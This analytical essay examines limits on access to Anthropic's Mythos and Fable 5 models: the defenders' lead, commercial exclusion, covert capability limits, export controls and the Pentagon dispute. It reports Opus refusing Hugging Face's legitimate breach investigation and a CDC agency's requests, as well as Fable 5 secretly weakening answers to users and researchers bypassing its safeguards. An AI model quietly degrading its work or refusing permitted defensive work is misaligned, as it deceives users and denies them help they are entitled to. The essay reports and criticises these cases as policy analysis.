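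Mythos Preview had a clearer lead at turning flaws into attacks. In May it was the strongest model on two new academic benchmarks of exploit writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. XBOW, which builds automated attack-testing tools, called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on the company's own test. Anthropic supported the development of both academic benchmarks, so the model's success in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks is more independent evidence.

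It is harder to say when a rival matched Mythos Preview. OpenAI's models could write working exploits by the autumn, but the results described above compare them only with one another, so they don't show whether or when one of them did. To date the end of the lead reliably, testers would have to run Mythos Preview and successive rival models on the same attacks, with the same tools and computing budget.

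The lead that matters most to defenders is the time before an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview. A rival that keeps its model behind an interface can still screen users, so if it caught up, Anthropic's commercial lead would shrink, but attackers would not necessarily gain access. None of the May results includes a date on which an open-weight model reached Mythos Preview's level, so the length of the defenders' lead is still unknown.

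Anthropic meanwhile narrowed the gap between its partners and the public. By October, as the CyScenarioBench results showed, the publicly available Opus 5.5 could do much advanced security work when Anthropic relaxed the model's safeguards. The partners' advantage in such work was now that the safeguards allowed them to do more.

An eight-month head start is long enough for a company that controls its code to find a flaw, patch it and update its servers. It would also be long enough to fix an open-source flaw if someone reviewed it promptly. It is too short when a flaw spends most of the year in Anthropic's queue, or when a finished firmware patch takes months to reach machines. The head start therefore most helped organisations that already had security staff.

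### Whether the restriction prevented misuse

Attackers have exploited 2 of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, or 0.45%. One was in Ghost, a system for publishing websites, and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a program for sharing files. Garrity argues that this undermines Anthropic's warnings about danger.

The low figure has at least two explanations. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, as Garrity suspects, or users may have installed the patches before attackers learned of the flaws, in which case careful disclosure worked. Under either explanation, the figure is weak evidence about misuse of Mythos. An attacker can exploit a published flaw without the model, and if someone did use Mythos to find and exploit an unknown flaw, that flaw probably wouldn't be credited to Anthropic or counted among the 442.

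In an August episode of the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity discussed VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026. The number of published CVEs had risen sharply, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited across all software was not growing from year to year. This would be expected if the restriction had kept a dangerous tool from attackers, but also if attackers already had enough old flaws to exploit. The period included less than three months of Glasswing, and investigators may discover some attacks only later.

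Measuring the effect of restricted sharing directly would require knowing what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The closest evidence comes from public models, which could already find many flaws without causing a visible rise in exploitation. But they were worse at writing exploits, the ability that worried Anthropic most, so their record can't show that a general release would have been harmless.

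The restriction did not keep everyone out. The group that reportedly used Mythos Preview without permission in April is not known to have attacked anyone, but Anthropic could not have counted on that. The restriction probably did deny most would-be attackers the easiest route to a model that could write exploits with little help, as long as no other developer offered one. This follows from what the model could do and who had access to it. The exploitation figures neither support nor contradict it.

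## Who is left out and who gains a commercial advantage

Security companies have long competed on talent, data and infrastructure. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, published in June 2026, they now also compete for access to AI models, and organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Two AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and they make money from those tools. The worry about this can be put as an argument:

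1. Access to the strongest model gives an organisation an advantage.
2. The developer decides who gets access.
3. The developer has commercial interests, as a supplier and often as a competitor.
4. A decision the developer makes for safety can therefore also favour the developer or its partners.

A developer could act purely for safety and still help its partners, so the partners' benefit isn't enough to show that it acted for commercial reasons.

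### What early access was worth

The best evidence that access is an advantage comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* by the economist Mosk (2026), which covers thirteen organisations with early access: Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk measured how the number of published flaws in their software changed after the launch, and compared this with the change at technology companies in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude. If something other than Mythos had led every company to publish more flaws, the number should have risen in both groups.

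Companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published relative to the excluded companies, an increase of about 36 per company each month. They published about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer to fix the flaws reported to them.

Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, and large American companies may have been about to search harder for flaws anyway. The Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules, and Anthropic bars them from all its models, so some of the difference may come from models other than Mythos. Mosk therefore also compared the partners with large companies outside China, but that comparison ends in June, when Anthropic expanded the programme. The partners probably gained a real advantage in finding flaws, but its exact size is uncertain.

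It is less clear that the partners suffered fewer attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' published flaws within a month, and after it this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a company publishes twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. Mosk notes that the fall was mostly in flaws that attackers were already using at the time of publication, which fits the idea that defenders now reach some flaws first. A drop in the number of attacks would be stronger evidence.

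Independent researchers, who did not have Mythos, lost business to the partners. Many of them earn bug bounties, which companies pay for each valid report of a flaw. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws as before in other companies' software. Some companies without the model therefore got more attention from human researchers, which partly made up for their exclusion.

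### Defenders without access

A model may refuse to help defenders when they most need it. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI agent. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. An investigator may have to show the model the intruder's code and ask what it does, and a classifier can easily mistake this for an attacker's request.

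This refusal probably protected nobody, because if an open-weight model could do the work, an attacker could have used one too. A restriction is worth the harm it does to defenders only where freely available models are clearly worse, as they were at writing exploits when Mythos Preview appeared. Hugging Face also had the staff and hardware to run its own model, which a small hospital would not have. The hospital could now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, but even Anthropic's two-day target is a long wait during a break-in.

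Some defenders had no realistic way to apply in the first months. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that no African organisation was in the Mythos programme, and that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could change a private American company's decision. Outsiders can't fully check the first claim, because Anthropic did not name all its partners. The paper's more important point is that once similar models spread, attackers can use them without anyone's approval, while poorly funded defenders may have had no time to prepare. An African bank that missed the first months of Glasswing could lose much of the benefit even if Anthropic admits it later.

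Defenders excluded by one developer can turn to another. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts the small group in Anthropic's Glasswing with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI said it was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. A researcher whom Anthropic rejects may therefore still get help from OpenAI. But the two companies' checks are similar, so a skilled amateur without certificates or an employer may fail both. Open-source maintainers can also get free credits and scans from Anthropic, though smaller projects may not qualify.

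Giving everyone the same access at the same time would end these exclusions, but attackers would get access too. An attacker needs only one working exploit, whereas a defender has to find the flaw, test a repair and wait for users to install it. Equal access on the first day would therefore favour the attacker in many cases. This is a strong argument for restricting exploit writing for a few months, but a much weaker one for refusing to analyse malware on a victim's own servers.

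### Approved researchers who cannot start

A developer's approval doesn't guarantee that the recipient can use the model. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined what happens to academics after they win access. It started with 15 publicly documented programmes and, on 19 September 2026, kept the ten that met its criteria. AI companies ran six of these, a public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three. The programmes offered credits, accounts or computing time, mostly for general research rather than for restricted models such as Mythos.

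Lavinda classified each programme's public terms in two separate AI-assisted passes, using the same ten categories. Where the results differed, the study reports both counts.

| What the public terms said | Programmes out of ten |
|---|---|
| Stated who was eligible | 9 |
| Admitted only certain types of institution | 5 |
| Did not state how long access lasted | 6 |
| Reported no measure of use or results | 7 |
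| Did not state who was liable | 5 or 7 |
| Gave no clear route from award to use without the institution's help | 8 or 9 |

Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements for the researcher's institution, but found only three across all ten programmes. The difficulty came later, when the terms were often unclear about what a researcher had to do before starting work. The last row of the table is the least reliable because the two passes gave the same classification for only five of the ten programmes, and the count includes unclear cases as well as definite obstacles.

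Lavinda also followed one award, a workspace for 25 people at an American university. The university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda, who ran the workspace, asked whether supervised students could use it with public scientific data. Lavinda received a ticket but had no substantive answer 18 days later, and still had none when the study came out. This is one case, reported by a participant, so it can't show how common the problem is.

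The developer may not be the only one deciding who gets access. It may count 25 places as awarded while the university lets nobody use them. If the award period has already started, a delay also shortens the time left to use the award. An 18-day delay would take up about 5% of a one-year award, or 10% of the roughly six-month period that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program sets for high-risk access. Universities with lawyers and security staff who routinely handle such requests will lose less time, so equal awards can still favour rich institutions.

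### Windsurf's lost access to Claude

In 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a customer whose programming tool relied heavily on Claude models, for openly commercial reasons. On 5 May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) recounts that within a month Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude 3 models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

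Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The shortage may well have been real, but it doesn't explain why Windsurf in particular lost out. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* (2025) reports that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity but Anthropic had refused. According to The American Bazaar, rival tools including Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 from the day it came out, while Windsurf did not.

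Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Anthropic had another motive, because it sells its own programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's treatment of Cursor and Copilot counts against this, because both also compete with Claude Code. The reported sale to OpenAI is a better explanation.

The decision hurt Windsurf even though the sale never happened. Some frustrated users left for competitors, and another company, Cognition, eventually bought Windsurf. Customers could still use Claude in the tool through their own Anthropic accounts, and Windsurf found other suppliers for the older Claude models. Anthropic went further in January 2026, according to press reports, when it blocked the AI company xAI from using Claude through Cursor, an Anthropic customer.

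Anthropic gave no safety reason for cutting off Windsurf, so the case shows that commercial interests can determine who gets its models, but not that the company disguises those interests as caution. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview purely for safety, but Lee reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that sceptics wondered whether the company couldn't serve more customers. Either reason would lead a company to start with a small group, so the group's size doesn't show which explanation is right.

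### Fable 5 and rival developers

Safety and commercial advantage are hardest to separate in Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that it released to the public on 9 June 2026. Anthropic passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a less capable model and told the user. Initially, Fable 5 would still answer requests about developing frontier language models, the most advanced kind, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user.

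Anthropic disclosed the practice in the system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. According to the original wording, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic could alter the user's request, shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of extra training. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

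Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. The limits target work such as designing AI chips, building the systems that train a model across many machines, and preparing the first and largest stage of training. The card also notes that Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. The same classifier therefore serves the safety goal and enforces a commercial rule.

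The hidden weakening caused an outcry even among people who usually support Anthropic's approach to safety. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 couldn't tell whether the model was bad at the task or had been deliberately weakened, and could have wasted days on it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly.

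Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days and apologised. It explained the secrecy by saying that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and block less legitimate work (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Users of Anthropic's apps can now see when a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, and programs that use the API get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic warned that users might see more mistaken blocks as a result. That seems worth accepting, because a user who knows about a block can complain or use another model.

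In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepted Fable 5's restrictions on hacking and bioweapons but accused Anthropic of using "safety" arguments "to hinder potential competitors". He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools. He also pointed out that Anthropic had benefited from open research, including Google researchers' freely published work on the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

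Ng's comparison holds for competition, but ordinary office software does not make its successors more dangerous. If Anthropic is right about the risk, helping every developer move faster could be harmful even if each one pays. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the limit, even if some were competitive, but he thought hiding it was a serious mistake.

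Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic allows itself to use its best model for the frontier research it restricts for others. If the danger is the overall pace of AI development, Anthropic's own research adds to it. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better than its rivals', but then a rule based on safety should exempt a competitor with equally good safeguards. The published limit depends on the subject of the request and makes no such exception. The rule therefore protects Anthropic's business whether or not a particular rival is dangerous. This doesn't prove a commercial motive, since checking every competitor's safeguards would be difficult.

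Goldman also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. The timing gave Anthropic a reason to care about competitors, but it had already forbidden customers to build competing models, so the filing does little to explain that concern.

### When refusing a customer breaks the law

American law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids monopolisation, and courts have occasionally applied it to a refusal to deal with a rival. Hovenkamp wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2022 that the standard for such cases is "virtually impossible to satisfy".

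There are two possible exceptions. The first comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a ski company ended a long-running joint ticket with a smaller competitor. Under this exception, a refusal is more suspicious when the companies previously had a profitable arrangement. The second concerns essential facilities, which competitors need and cannot reasonably replace. In 1912, the Supreme Court required the owners of railway bridges across the Mississippi to give competitors access, according to Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Facilities* (2023). The court now treats such claims with great scepticism, partly because determined rivals often find a substitute, according to the Network Law Review.

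Plaintiffs can still bring these claims, however. In *Viamedia* (2020), an appeals court rejected the cable company Comcast's argument that an earlier Supreme Court ruling had ended them. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, cites the case in his slides *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026).

Windsurf might have compared itself with the smaller ski company, since Anthropic had ended an existing business relationship. But it would have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, for which American courts usually look for a market share well over half. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to AI models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Windsurf also used other suppliers, so it would have been hard to argue that Claude was an essential facility.

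Mythos Preview looked more like the railway bridge in April 2026, because nobody else offered a model as good at writing exploits. Even then, security companies could find many flaws with other models, and they have had more alternatives since. A lawsuit would probably take longer than Anthropic's lead lasted.

The ban on building competing models raises a different legal issue, because Anthropic supplies the customer but restricts what the customer may do. Kades draws this distinction in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, using the example of Facebook, which allegedly let app developers use its platform on conditions that discouraged them from working with its competitors. He does not consider such conditions automatically illegal, but argues that courts should not treat them as simple refusals to deal. Koenig (2025) reports in *Big Tech's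 Refusal-To-Deal Defense Hits A Wall* that Apple, Google and other companies accused of locking in customers had failed to persuade judges to treat the claims as refusal-to-deal cases.

A challenger to Anthropic's ban might therefore avoid the strictest test but would still have to show harm to competition. The ban also differs from Facebook's alleged conditions. Anthropic's customers may buy models from OpenAI, but they may not use Claude to compete with Anthropic.

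Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers similar conduct under the name "refusal to supply". It applies to dominant companies, so a complainant would again have to start with Anthropic's market position.

### An alliance of large companies

Antitrust law treats agreements between companies more strictly than one company's own decisions, and proving that an agreement is illegal does not always require showing monopoly power. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Soon after Glasswing began, the legal scholar Madhavi Singh argued in *ProMarket* that the project risked violating Section 1 because its members might exchange information that reduced competition between them, and might together shut out competitors. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser before smaller rivals could, and CrowdStrike had access to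 the model, which smaller security firms lacked.

There is little evidence of an agreement to exclude anyone. Anthropic says it chose the partners itself, and a supplier's choice of customers is not a boycott by those customers. Singh's case would be much stronger if, for example, CrowdStrike had asked Anthropic to keep a competitor out and Anthropic had agreed. No such request is publicly known. The exchange of information is a more realistic concern, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing and all took part. Describing a flaw in shared software is unlikely to affect prices, but discussing future products or what to charge for security could.

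Anthropic has made the group less exclusive. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said in April that OpenAI would be welcome "in principle" and that a third party could eventually run the project, according to Digital Today. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that Anthropic later let partners share findings and best practices with other companies' security teams and the public, which helps companies outside the group. Adding OpenAI would also answer part of the complaint about exclusion, but with more competitors in the group, the limits on what they may discuss would matter more.

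Singh recommends that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed collaboration. The department sped up this process for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The letter could limit what partners exchange, how long they have exclusive access and whether they may use the model to improve the products they sell. Companies might also welcome a clear answer in advance. A writer in Lawfare argued in 2026 that uncertainty about competition law discourages AI developers from working together on safety.

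The restriction on improving products would be hard to justify in cybersecurity, because forbidding CrowdStrike to improve its software would protect competition but harm its customers. Giving CrowdStrike's competitors the same access would be better, provided they can keep it secure. Anthropic's October tiers are a step toward this because they let small security firms apply, though the first partners had a six-month head start.

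Ramzanali and Rajan propose a more general solution, a law requiring AI developers to treat similar customers alike in access, price, speed and quality. The law would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. It would allow exceptions for unlawful activity and security risks, so a developer could still keep a model like Mythos from the public. But if CrowdStrike received the model and a smaller competitor with equally good security did not, the developer would have to explain the difference. Deciding whether the two firms are alike would be hard, since much of the relevant evidence, such as how well each protects its accounts, is confidential.

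## When governments set or contest the limits

A developer can choose who uses its model only as far as its own government allows. In June 2026 the US government cut off two Anthropic models that it considered too widely available, and it asked OpenAI to release a new model only to customers that officials had approved. Earlier that year, as a customer of Anthropic, the government had demanded fewer limits on its own use of Claude, and it blacklisted the company for refusing.

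### A voluntary review and a compulsory order

In early June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that participation was voluntary and that the framework was still incomplete at the end of June. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without a statute, and the order relied on none.

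On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

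Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", when a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, so an export rule could apply to a foreign engineer in Anthropic's own office. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. It isn't clear that export controls suit a model offered through structured access, since a customer in Paris receives the model's answers while the weights can stay on American servers. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so outsiders could not examine its legal reasoning.

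The stated concern was narrower than the ban. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem limited and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He is one expert with his own business interests, but the government published no evidence that could be used to check his view.

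Anthropic had chosen Mythos users for the software they protect, but the Commerce Department's ban sorted people by nationality. That test would exclude a French engineer who repairs flaws for an American hospital but not an American criminal. Sorting by nationality makes sense if the main fear is a foreign intelligence service, but nationality has little to do with whether someone can get around a safeguard.

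### How access returned

The department relaxed the ban in stages, first authorising release to "specific trusted partners", according to the title of a June briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, cited in Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that neither model needed an export licence any longer. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days between the ban and this letter.

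On 1 July Anthropic announced that the US government had lifted the export controls, but not all users regained access that day. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company planned to bring Fable 5 back gradually and said Mythos 5 was cleared for release to US organisations. Defenders abroad therefore could not assume that they would regain Mythos 5, the stronger model, as soon as the licence requirement ended.

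OpenAI had meanwhile accepted a restriction without an export order. On 26 June it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would go only to partners approved by the administration, about 20 customers at first. OpenAI did not name them. It said the model was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It expected a wider release within weeks and objected to the government's approval process becoming "the long-term default".

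Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's partners itself, but OpenAI needed the government to approve its partners. A security firm that wanted GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to satisfy both OpenAI and government officials, without knowing the criteria either used.

### Why critics call this licensing

A licensing system requires permission before an activity and penalises anyone who goes ahead without it. The June order created no such requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

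The argument depends on reading the order and the ban together. If a developer declines the voluntary review, the Commerce Department can still stop it from serving foreigners within a day, which may force the developer to shut the model down for everyone. Submitting the model beforehand is therefore much safer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this kind of compulsory preapproval when Trump signed the order, and counted the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

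Just Security had expected the courts to block any permit system that lacked a basis in statute. That may be right, but courts can rule only if someone sues. OpenAI complied with a request, which left little to challenge, and the ban on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days. A developer that sued would also risk annoying the officials who review its next model.

The word "licensing" fits imperfectly because the export ban did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans, and a developer that could verify every user's nationality might have kept its domestic business. In other respects the arrangement is harder on developers than an ordinary licence, for which applicants can usually read the criteria, learn how long a decision should take and appeal against a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not release it. Conner lists basic questions that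 were still unanswered in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that officials were using regulation to punish Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The history makes this plausible, but OpenAI had no such quarrel and soon faced a milder restriction. Because officials have not published their criteria, the suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss. That is a good reason to publish them, even if every decision so far was sound.

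In its statement of 12 June, reported in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law. The government also helps review new applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access. In these reviews, officials help judge one organisation's case for testing critical systems, a much narrower decision than withdrawing a model from all its users.

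### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic kept too much control. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out largely undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used special versions named Claude Gov. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

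The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed analyzing foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

Anthropic could not enforce these two limits by technical means. It could not see the department's requests. Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the system could not block requests. Anthropic therefore had less control over the Pentagon's use of Claude than over an ordinary customer's. It relied on the contract, much as the publisher of an open-weight model relies on its licence, although here both sides had agreed to the terms.

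In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so letting Anthropic keep the prohibitions would have required an exception to his policy.

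Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each prohibition. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

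The department mainly argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces operate, within the law, and that a supplier should not hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that the department call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of the prohibitions. If he described the proposal accurately, his objection was reasonable, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't be expected to wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the company did nothing to stop it.

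An earlier incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, gave the government a more practical reason for concern. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the outcome. Still, the incident shows that a restriction meant for the public can hinder a government agency in doing its job.

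### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

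Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave those that depended on it six months to change over. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

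According to evidence the government did not rebut, reinstating the measures would cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. Losing the agreement alone was an ordinary commercial risk that Anthropic had shown it would accept. The wider ban would also have signaled to every other supplier that the government could penalize similar demands.

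### Two designations and two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, and they came to opposite conclusions.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
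| Decision | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Consequence | Anthropic is entitled to have the designation set aside, and to a permanent injunction | The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing before penalizing it. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Nobody had shown that Anthropic was likely to do so. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the department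 and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it.

By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings are obscure. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company, but Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this. She cited Michael's friendly email, continuing talks about using Mythos, and news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Her ruling still allowed the department to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

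The Washington court reviewed the other designation and deferred more to the department. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work it considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

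The judges disagreed partly about which kind of risk matters. Lin's findings about installed models address the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off remotely. They are a less complete answer to the fear that it might train the next version to refuse certain tasks, because tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this is true of every supplier's models. If a supplier is treated as a security risk for stating openly what it won't allow, other suppliers have an incentive to keep their reservations to themselves, which would not make the Pentagon any safer.

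Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The court had still not decided on the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work, but the California ruling protects Anthropic against the much broader ban that Trump and Hegseth announced.

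### Countries that depend on American suppliers

Foreign governments have no say in these decisions, although their hospitals and power companies may rely on the same models. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey noted in August that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, with no warning and no remedy under their contracts. A better contract with Anthropic would not have helped much, because the company could not lawfully provide access that its own government had forbidden.

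Few countries could afford the obvious alternative of training their own leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such models. They instead recommend a combination of measures, including regional cooperation, running models on domestic hardware and better basic security. They also think most of the danger is still to come, since most successful intrusions exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

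One of their proposals is for dependent countries to negotiate guarantees of access. Such a guarantee would presumably let approved defenders in an allied country keep using a model when the US government withdraws it from other foreigners. The US government would have to give the guarantee, and it would work only if Anthropic could identify those defenders immediately. Identifying them was the practical difficulty in June, and the identity checks Anthropic introduced in October should reduce it.

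Better identity checks could also leave allies more exposed to a ban. The June ban cut off American customers too, which gave the government a strong reason to end it quickly. If Anthropic can separate users by nationality next time, officials could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access. Fewer American companies would then object, so allies would do well to negotiate a guarantee of access before the next ban.

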